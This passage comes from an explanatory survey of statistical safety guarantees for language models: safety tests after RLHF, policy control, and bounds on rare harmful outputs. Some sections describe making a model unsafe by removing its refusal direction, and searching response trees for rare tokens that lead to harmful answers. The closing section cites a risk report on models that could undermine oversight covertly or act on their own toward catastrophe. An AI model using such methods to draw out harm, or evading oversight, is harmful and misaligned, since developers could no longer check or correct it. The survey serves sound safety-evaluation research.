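The test computes Student's t bound on the candidate's average cost and returns the candidate if the bound is acceptable. The theorem is the one-line argument above, assuming that the average test score is normally distributed, the test scores are independent, and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound on the raw scores with 0 instead of τ. At τ = −12, it would accept a model with an average cost of −1. Subtracting τ from each score before the test corrects this, and the theorem then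 holds for every τ.

Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three small language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Where the cost model rated both methods' responses as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher than Safe RLHF's 70% of the time for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5. A stricter constraint can't raise the highest reward that training could reach, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as HC-RLHF's different optimisation algorithm. On 100 new prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, HC-RLHF's LLaMA model won 46 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 29, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

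Two experiments address the guarantee itself. In the first, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, using resampled training sets of 1,000 data points, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed, and every one was safe according to the cost model on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%$$

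This is just below the permitted 10%, but a single failure would have raised it to about 15%. The trials also shared one original data set, so they weren't fully independent.

A larger weakness is that no unsafe candidate reached the test. A test that passed everything would have produced the same results, so the experiment is evidence that pessimistic training works, but it gives almost no evidence about the safety test. Evaluating the test would require running it on candidates with average costs slightly above τ and counting how many pass.

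The second experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Each entry in the table comes from a single run.

| Tolerance τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per setting isn't enough to estimate a failure rate for Safe RLHF. The results do show that a method without a statistical test can return a model that violates a strict limit.

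### What a cost of zero means

This guarantee covers a learned cost model's scores, not harm itself. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't fix this, because training lowers the scores partly by favoring responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, and the cost model makes the same error on similar responses to new prompts.

HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, and these comparisons can't determine where the threshold of 0 lies on the cost scale. Adding any amount b(x) to the cost of every response to prompt x leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. For a question about picking locks, costs of 3 for full instructions and −1 for a refusal fit the comparisons exactly as well as costs of 13 and 9. But the shift changes a policy's average cost by the average of b(x) over the prompts. Two cost models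 can therefore fit every human judgement equally well while one puts a policy's average below 0 and the other puts it above. The network's starting weights and training settings, which have nothing to do with harm, determine which model training produces. If b(x) varies between prompts, a change in the mix of prompts can also shift the average cost even though the policy responds to each prompt as before.

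Safe RLHF partly addressed this problem by adding training terms to its cost model that raise the scores of responses people labelled harmful and lower the scores of those labelled harmless. These terms tie a score of 0 to a human judgement. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left them out, so neither τ = 0 nor τ = −12 has a fixed meaning in their work.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the extra terms don't fully solve the problem either. Labelling k responses to a prompt gives k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons dominate as k grows. They construct a case with five responses, and therefore ten comparisons, in which the cost model gives a positive score, meaning unsafe, to a response labelled safe because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. They also report that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example,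 a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scores this response as unsafe, at 0.80.

Pandit and colleagues replace the comparisons with a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold has a rough meaning and Hoeffding's bound applies. The classifier agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, so the true share of harmful responses could differ from its figure by up to 8 percentage points, which is too much if the tolerance is 2%. The method is described as "certifiable" but has no failure probability δ. Its theorem limits how far an exact optimum of the training objective can exceed the cost limit, and nobody can confirm that a trained network has reached that optimum.

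An easier remedy keeps the comparisons. The developer can generate responses to the same prompts from both the candidate and the starting model and bound the average difference in cost, so that b(x) cancels for each prompt. The truth of the claim "on average, the candidate's responses cost at least 4 less than the starting model's" then doesn't depend on which version of the cost model is used, as long as the versions fit the comparisons equally well. The data can still be insufficient to support such a claim. At a difference of 12, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would judge the lower-cost response more harmful about six times in a million, a rate too low for any ordinary data set to confirm.

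The safety test can follow any training method, including methods that leave the network unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses from a fixed model and chooses the one with the highest value of r − λC, where λ is set on a small set of prompts so that the expected cost meets τ. The paper proves a result about how accurately this procedure estimates λ, but it does not include a final safety test. Adding one would take a few thousand more prompts.

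### Requiring an improvement under R*

HC-RLHF's guarantee is about a learned score. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, aim for a guarantee about R* itself, given only a data set of preferences. Their algorithm is Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement (POSTPI). The user chooses an initial policy π_init and a confidence level, and the algorithm ensures that

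$$\Pr\big(\text{POSTPI returns a policy }\pi\text{ with }V_{R^*}^{\pi}<V_{R^*}^{\pi_{\text{init}}}\big)\le\delta$$

Tse and colleagues support this with theory and with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks. They report that the algorithm reliably provides the guarantee in these experiments.

The comparison with π_init avoids the difficulties with the threshold, because it depends only on which policy is better, and adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which one is. But a gap remains between a learned model and what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that preferences carry information about R* only through a model of how people choose, so a guarantee of this form has to include such a model among its assumptions. HC-RLHF's theorem doesn't need one, because it is not about R*.

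The kitchen robot shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose a new policy stows six more plates each evening but breaks 0.1 more, and the owner values each stowed plate at 1. If the owner's preferences rule out a harm above 40 per breakage, the new policy gains at least 6 − 0.1 × 40 = 2 and is certainly an improvement. If they rule out only harms above 100, the change could be as bad as 6 − 10 = −4, and a sound test has to reject the policy. Running the robot for longer would not help, because the missing information is about the owner's preferences. Asking the owner to compare one broken plate with 50 unstowed ones a few times would settle whether the policy is an improvement.

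The standard is also only as good as the initial policy. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of its answers, a replacement that does so in 4.9% may pass. Tse and colleagues let the user choose any initial policy, including a stronger one, but fewer candidates will then beat it.

### Limiting how far a policy may depart from a safe one

A pass-or-fail test discards a candidate that is almost safe enough. Prinster and colleagues instead move the candidate towards a policy already known to be safe until its estimated risk is acceptable. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most τ, and an optimised policy π₁ of unknown safety. It caps the ratio between them at β:

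$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

If π₀ takes some action 1% of the time and π₁ takes it 30% of the time, a cap of β = 5 cuts the 30% to 5%, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

To choose β, the method uses losses recorded while the safe policy was running. Each recorded action has a weight w_i, which is how much more likely the capped policy is to take that action than the policy that took it. This is importance sampling again, but the cap also limits the weights. The developer tries values of β from the smallest upwards and keeps the last one before the following condition fails:

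$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\tau$$

Here ℓ_i is the recorded loss, B is the largest possible loss, and w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. The terms with w_max assume the worst case, in which the next action has both the largest weight and the largest loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded actions broke a rule, with a loss of 1 each, and τ = 0.05. At some cap, those ten actions each have a weight of 4, which is also w_max, and all 1,000 weights add up to 1,000. The left side is (40 + 4)/1,004 = 0.044, so this cap passes. At a looser cap, where the weight is 5, the left side is 55/1,005 = 0.055, which is above τ, so the search stops.

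The direction of the search matters. If the developer estimated the risk at every cap and picked the loosest one that looked safe, the choice would favour caps whose risk estimates were too low by chance.

To act, the agent uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability

$$\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big)$$

If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted actions follow the capped policy, and nobody has to compute the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1, which would be infeasible for whole sentences. When β is large, drawing from π₁ and rejecting actions that exceed the cap is more efficient. A developer can change the tolerance by recomputing β, without retraining.

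Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most τ + max(τ, B − τ)·ε, where ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration point replaces another. With τ = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. As in other conformal methods, the bound holds on average over possible calibration sets and has no δ. The theorem requires exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, these depend on every order in which the data could have arrived, so in practice Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate w_max from samples.

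The first of three main experiments tests a related method for filtering medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The setting is a confidence threshold, and the filter deletes claims that score below it. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. Deleting a true claim raises this share, so a stricter filter can increase the loss, which ordinary conformal risk control doesn't allow. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the false share at or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

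The second experiment applies policy control to active learning, where a model chooses which data points to learn from next. On three data sets, about robot arms, aerofoils and health care use, the method held violations of an artificial constraint at the target of τ = 0.2 while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences, which are like proteins that a cell can't produce, soon exceeded 80%. The method controlled this risk, and the sequences still improved. The best results came with a tolerance above 60%, where the policy wasted fewer evaluations than an uncontrolled one. This supports the claim that caution can save effort, but such a high tolerance is sensible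 only because an infeasible sequence does no harm. None of the experiments used a tolerance suited to serious harm, such as one in 10,000. Calibration would be a problem at that level because the safe policy's records might contain no harmful actions to reweight.

*SPoRt* (2025) bounds the probability that a new policy breaks a safety rule during an episode, using the maximum ratio between its action probabilities and those of a safe policy. Such bounds are weak for long episodes because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is at most 1.1 times as likely as the safe policy to take each action, a sequence of 50 actions can be up to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as likely. A violation rate of one in 10,000 under the safe policy could then rise to 1.2%.

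### Limiting harm to individuals

All the guarantees so far concern averages, and a policy can improve an average while harming many people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximises average welfare treats everyone. POSTPI could also return that policy if R* is average welfare and the initial policy treats nobody.

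Jin and Egami bound a different probability. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, each either good (1) or bad (0). Their method learns a rule for whom to treat that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{the rule treats the next person and }Y(1)<Y(0)\big)\le\tau$$

Nobody sees the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so even past data contain no confirmed case of harm. But we can infer that treatment did not harm a treated person with a good outcome and would not have harmed an untreated person with a bad one. Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins for harm to compute a conformal p-value for each new person, which is small when the data are strong evidence against harm. Their rule is to treat a person only if the p-value is at most τ.

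In a randomised experiment, conformal policy learning's guarantee holds for any sample size and doesn't depend on a correct model of outcomes. It is an average over the data and the next person, so, like conformal policy control's guarantee, it has no δ. Conformal policy learning limits a harm that one can't observe, whereas conformal policy control limits an observable loss and needs a safe policy's records and the probabilities of its actions. Conformal policy learning needs either randomised treatment or a good model of how people came to be treated or of how their outcomes depend on treatment. If it relies on a model, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. Jin and Egami use it to decide who should have a conversation with an AI system that aims to weaken their belief in conspiracy theories.

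The guarantee bounds the probability that a person is both treated and harmed. If τ is 5% and the rule treats only 5% of people, the guarantee would hold even if every treated person were harmed.

### How many returned policies are unsafe

Seldonian guarantees have the same form. The failure probability δ bounds the chance that the algorithm returns a policy and the policy is unsafe. But a user who has received a policy wants to know the chance that it is unsafe given that the algorithm returned it.

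Suppose a Seldonian algorithm is run 1,000 times, each time with its own data, and 90% of the candidate policies are unsafe. Unsafe candidates pass the test 5% of the time, and safe ones pass 30% of the time.

| | Candidates | Returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 900 | 45 |
| Safe | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 |

The algorithm returned an unsafe policy in 4.5% of runs, so it met its guarantee at δ = 0.05. Yet 45 of the 75 policies it returned, or 60%, were unsafe. This share is much higher than in the earlier example of 1,000 tested policies, where safe candidates always passed, because here the test rejects most safe candidates too. If more test data raised the pass rate of safe candidates from 30% to 90%, the share would fall to 33%. If better training instead made half the candidates safe, with their pass rate still at 30%, the share would fall to 14%.

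Nobody can observe how many candidates are unsafe, but a developer can observe how many pass, and that is enough for an upper limit:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{returned})=\frac{\Pr(\text{returned and unsafe})}{\Pr(\text{returned})}\le\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{returned})}$$

In the example, 7.5% of candidates pass, so up to 67% of those returned could be unsafe. If 80% passed, the limit would be about 6%. All 30 of Chittepu and colleagues' candidates passed, so the pass rate is at least 90.5% with 95% confidence. With δ = 0.1, at most about 11% of the models returned under those conditions would be unsafe by the cost model's standard. A pass rate close to δ should worry a developer, because most of the models that pass may be unsafe ones that passed by chance.

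The 60% is pessimistic in one respect, because an unsafe policy passes 5% of the time only if its true cost is barely above τ. In the earlier chatbot test, with 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 0.10 and τ = 0.02, a policy with a true cost of 0.022 would pass the t test only about 0.2% of the time. So most unsafe policies that pass are only slightly over the limit. By the same calculation, a policy needs a true cost of about 0.0154 to pass 90% of the time.

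A developer may also respond to "No Solution Found" by trying again. Suppose the developer in the example retrains whenever the test rejects a candidate, using fresh data each time, until one passes. This takes about 13 attempts on average, each with a failure probability of 5%, and the policy that finally passes is unsafe with probability 60%. To keep the chance of ever returning an unsafe policy below δ, the developer can divide δ among the attempts in advance, for example δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and δ/8 for the third. With δ = 0.05, the fifth attempt has a failure probability of 0.0016, and Hoeffding's margin is 47% wider than at 0.05.

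## Bounding the chance of rare harmful outputs in language models

The safety tests described so far limit an average cost. A tolerance such as 0.02 may be sensible for rudeness or poor advice, but a developer might want fewer than one response in a million to contain instructions that would help someone make a chemical weapon. With 4,000 test responses, Hoeffding's upper bound is far above that rate even if all of them are harmless.

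### The exact binomial bound and the rule of three

A tighter bound exists when each response is simply harmful or harmless. Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from users' traffic, samples one response to each, and finds x harmful responses. If the failure rate is p, then x has a binomial distribution with no other unknowns. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only δ:

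$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=\delta$$

The formula uses exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so the bound holds for every sample size. If no response is harmful, only the term (1−p)ⁿ remains, and

$$p_U=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for }\delta=0.05$$

This is the rule of three. The numerator grows if the test finds failures.

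| Harmful responses found | 95% upper bound | With n = 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 12 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 16 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 26 in 10,000 |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which gives a looser bound of 3.7/n when there are no failures.

A bound of one in a million requires about three million harmless responses in a row, to prompts that the model doesn't treat differently from real ones. Even at that rate, a system that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

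### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for flight-control systems is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a system meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig.

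They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is correct only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at that level takes as much testing as the original problem. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An assessor who has no strong prior opinion and has seen a program run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

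For a chatbot, that last result means that after three million harmless responses, there is an even chance that the next three million will also be harmless. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day produces three million responses in about four minutes.

The warning about independence also applies to language models. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 queries, and a filter misses one in 1,000 of the harmful responses in its test set. The rate of harmful responses that get past the filter is one in a million queries only if the filter does equally well on this model's failures. If those failures are unusual enough that the filter misses a tenth of them, the rate is one in 10,000.

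However, a chatbot is much easier to test than an aircraft. A developer can sample millions of responses in parallel, so a rate of one in a million can be tested, though this takes a lot of computation. The developer can also calculate the exact probability of any particular response by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to each token. The developer can therefore study a harmful response that would almost never appear in a sample.

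### One prompt or a distribution of prompts

The rate p is an average over users' prompts, so it determines how many harmful responses to expect in total. A user's chance of obtaining one by repeating a single prompt x depends instead on p(x), the probability of a harmful response to that prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one response per prompt can miss most of the prompts that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sampled five small open-weight models 10,000 times on each of 313 undisguised harmful requests, and an automatic judge scored the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to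 17.9%.

A bound for one prompt may also not hold for an ordinary paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to bypass safeguards. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated p(x) of about one in eight million, while the rewrite with the highest estimate had 28%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap, but in ordinary sampling the rewrites with high estimates did produce harmful responses sooner.

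### Sound bounds from searching the possible responses

Nazeri and colleagues use the token probabilities to obtain a lower bound on p(x) that has no sampling error. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Their method searches part of this tree and passes each partial response to an oracle, a procedure that labels text as harmful or harmless. If a partial response is already harmful, so is every continuation of it, and the method adds the partial response's whole probability to a running total. The search finds only some of the harmful branches, so the total can never exceed p(x).

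The tree is far too large to explore fully, so the search has to choose which branches to follow. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, average the network's internal activations over each group, and take the difference between the averages as a "harmful" direction. The search prioritizes branches that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound is looser but still valid.

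They tested the method on Phi-4 and two Llama models with prompts about explosives, bank robbery and breaking into Wi-Fi networks. For one explosives prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the search found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the chance of a harmful response after 1,000 generated tokens, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found nothing. But the reported intervals imply that this budget allowed only about a dozen to a hundred complete responses, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a serious sampling effort would find. More persuasively, the search found an odd token that led to harmful answers and was improbable but always among the model's top ten choices. A developer could use such findings in further training.

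A small lower bound is not evidence of safety. For a prompt about robbing a bank, ordinary sampling from Llama-3.1-8B put the chance of a harmful output at 8.6%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 20.7%. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 in a billion, roughly 20 million times smaller than the estimate. Both results can be true, but a reader who mistook the lower bound for an estimate would greatly underestimate the risk.

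For an upper bound, the search must also count everything it hasn't examined. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this. If V is the total probability of responses found to be harmful and U is the total probability of unresolved branches, then

$$V\;\le\;p(x)\;\le\;V+U$$

BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the network. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 adversarial prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if p(x) exceeds 10% and safe otherwise. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 toxicity prompts as risky, compared with 52 for a sampling-based method that used over three times as many runs. On 50 of the prompts, BEAVER certified 47 as risky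 for the same model, while Wadhwa and colleagues' implementation of the Nazeri search certified 20 with a similar budget.

The upper bounds are too loose for rare harms. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, resolving every branch above one in 10,000 took about 6,100 runs of the network per prompt and left an average U of 0.153. The upper bound can't be below U, so it averaged at least 15%, even though responses were at most 32 tokens long. A model can phrase a refusal in a huge number of ways, each improbable, and the search would have to resolve nearly all of them to get an upper bound of one in a million, which is even harder for longer answers.

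Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a distribution of prompts by applying the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of prompts certified as risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on the code task, 155 of 300 prompts were certified as risky, so with 95% confidence at least 46% of the prompts in their adversarial distribution are risky. A valid upper bound has to count all 120 unresolved prompts as risky, because some of them may be, and the interval's upper end of 57% doesn't account for them.

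### Estimates from a model made unsafe

Most other methods produce estimates, which may be closer to the truth than a sound bound but can err in either direction. An early study of language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated how often a small transformer's most probable next token would be a particular token, given random prompts of a certain kind. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. One method was to search for prompts that produce the token, then correct for the bias introduced by the search. Another was to split the network's internal activations into two parts and recombine them across observations, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. The search method had lower error on average.

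*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how both methods can fail. The search often finds no suitable prompt and returns an estimate of zero, and recombining the parts treats them as independent when they may only be uncorrelated. The paper's alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before it, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and no stage requires many samples. But the method draws its samples from a fitted model of the network's activations, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

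Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response of any kind to a given prompt. They create an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the internal direction associated with refusals, sample responses from it, and use importance sampling to correct for the change:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here π is the original model, q is the unsafe one, and h(y) is 1 if the judge labels response y as harmful and 0 otherwise. To avoid extreme weights, Angell and colleagues tune how strongly to remove the refusal direction, how much to mix the two models, and how many tokens to generate before switching back to the original.

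On the 313 requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method reportedly estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs, but it can be far too low in almost every run. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful response with probability one in a million and another with probability one in 10,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in 100,000 samples. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance of never seeing the second kind, and the estimate is then about one in a million, while the true probability is about 100 times higher. An upper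 confidence bound would need a limit on how large the weights of unseen harmful responses can be, and no such limit is known for real models.

The smallest estimates also lack a direct check. The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful output, so it doesn't test estimates such as the 5 in a trillion reported for one request to Phi-4.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

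Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than the developer has tested. They compute p(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line:

$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

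They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts has a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast for the worst 1 in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. If the second figure were 10^(−4.5), the forecast would be 0.3%, so a threefold change in that figure changes the forecast almost sixfold.

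To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

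If a developer used the forecast as an upper bound, the bound's failure probability δ would be about 0.34. Multiplying every forecast by a safety factor could reduce δ, if the factor were chosen so that only 5% of past forecasts would have been too low. But the developer can test that factor only at scales where they can check the forecasts, and the forecasts are most useful at larger scales. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt. Most of their tests track one fixed sentence per substance and so miss other wordings of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues' estimates would help with this because they count any response the judge labels as harmful.

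| Method | Result | Applies to | Main assumptions besides a correct judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling with Clopper–Pearson | upper and lower confidence bounds | one prompt or a distribution | independent samples |
| Guided search (Nazeri and colleagues) | sound lower bound | one prompt | exact token probabilities; later text can't undo harm |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | sound upper and lower bounds | one prompt | exact token probabilities; useful only for short responses |
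| Unsafe model (Angell and colleagues) | estimate | one prompt | the unsafe model often gives every important kind of harmful response |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | forecast | the worst of many prompts | the straight line continues; prompts come from the same distribution |

For a rare harm in responses of ordinary length, only Clopper–Pearson gives a useful upper bound, and it needs 3/τ harmless samples for a tolerance of τ. The other methods are better for showing that a model is unsafe or deciding where to look for harmful outputs.

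### What an imperfect judge does to the bound

Reading three million responses at one minute each would take about 25 years of full-time work, so developers use another language model or a trained classifier as the judge. If the judge misses harmful responses, an upper bound on harm can be too low, and if it flags harmless ones, a lower bound can be too high.

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of harmless responses that it flags. The overall share flagged is

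$$r=\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)+\mathrm{TPR}\,p$$

The rate at which the judge flags responses, r, is at least its true positive rate (TPR) times the rate of harmful responses, p. Dividing an upper bound on r by the TPR therefore gives an upper bound on p. If the judge flags none of 4,000 responses, r is at most 7.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The corresponding bound on p is 8.3 in 10,000 if the TPR is 90%, and 75 in 10,000 if it is 10%.

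The TPR has to be estimated too. Suppose people confirm that 50 responses are harmful and the judge flags all 50. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally between the two estimates gives a lower bound of 93% on the TPR and an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on p. This assumes that the 50 are a random sample of the harmful responses the model would give in use. In practice they'll probably come from red-teaming or other models, because the model rarely gives harmful responses itself. If training also used this judge, the harmful responses that remain are likely to be the ones it misses.

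False alarms are easier to deal with, because people can review whatever the judge flags. With an FPR of 0.1%, three million harmless responses produce about 3,000 flags, which is a manageable number. Without this review, a developer has to subtract the false alarms statistically. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do so by converting the tolerance τ on true harm into a tolerance on the share flagged:

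$$\tau'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\tau$$

Their test estimates both rates from a small set of human labels and lowers the threshold to allow for the error in those estimates. Suppose τ = 5%, TPR = 90% and FPR = 2%, with the rates estimated from 200 harmful and 800 harmless responses. Then τ′ is 6.4%. With 10,000 judged responses and δ = 0.05, the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 5.5% of them. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing an unacceptable model is at most δ plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. In their experiments on toxic comments and chatbot safety, the test kept to the 5% limit, and with a good judge it passed acceptable models more often than a test using the human labels alone.

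They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and the required sample sizes also become impossibly large. With τ at one in a million, an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, τ′ is 0.1000899%. To distinguish this from the 0.1% expected of a perfectly harmless model, the developer would need to measure the FPR on more than three billion human-labelled harmless responses.

Evidence about current judges is discouraging but incomplete. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced by attacks on four open-weight models, and found that many were harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were often right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. For responses to undisguised requests, for example, one judge was right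 45% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 58% with Gemma-27B. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee accuracy, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

These accuracies probably understate how well the judges do on ordinary text, because the sample included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged and so left out the many obvious refusals. They still cast doubt on the finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 74% of requests after 10,000 samples, because that finding relied on StrongREJECT. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, a request that produces only harmless responses still has a 63% chance of at least one being flagged in 10,000 samples.

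The study gives no figure for the harms StrongREJECT misses, because people labelled only what it had flagged. An upper bound depends on that figure, which probably varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge with an average TPR of 90% might flag nearly all violent responses and almost no dangerous financial advice, and further sampling with the same judge would not reveal the difference. Developers therefore need to measure the TPR separately for each kind of harm the guarantee covers.

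## Why the field has been slow to state guarantees

AI developers publish many claims about the safety of their models but seldom include a failure probability and a list of assumptions. Most claims use words such as "low" and "unlikely".

### What developers publish instead

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument from eight claims. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects behaviour in many situations is "very unlikely", and if it exists, catastrophic harm from it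 is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Anthropic combines such claims by splitting the risk into kinds of misalignment and factoring each one:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_i \Pr(M_i)\times\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}\mid M_i]\times u_i$$

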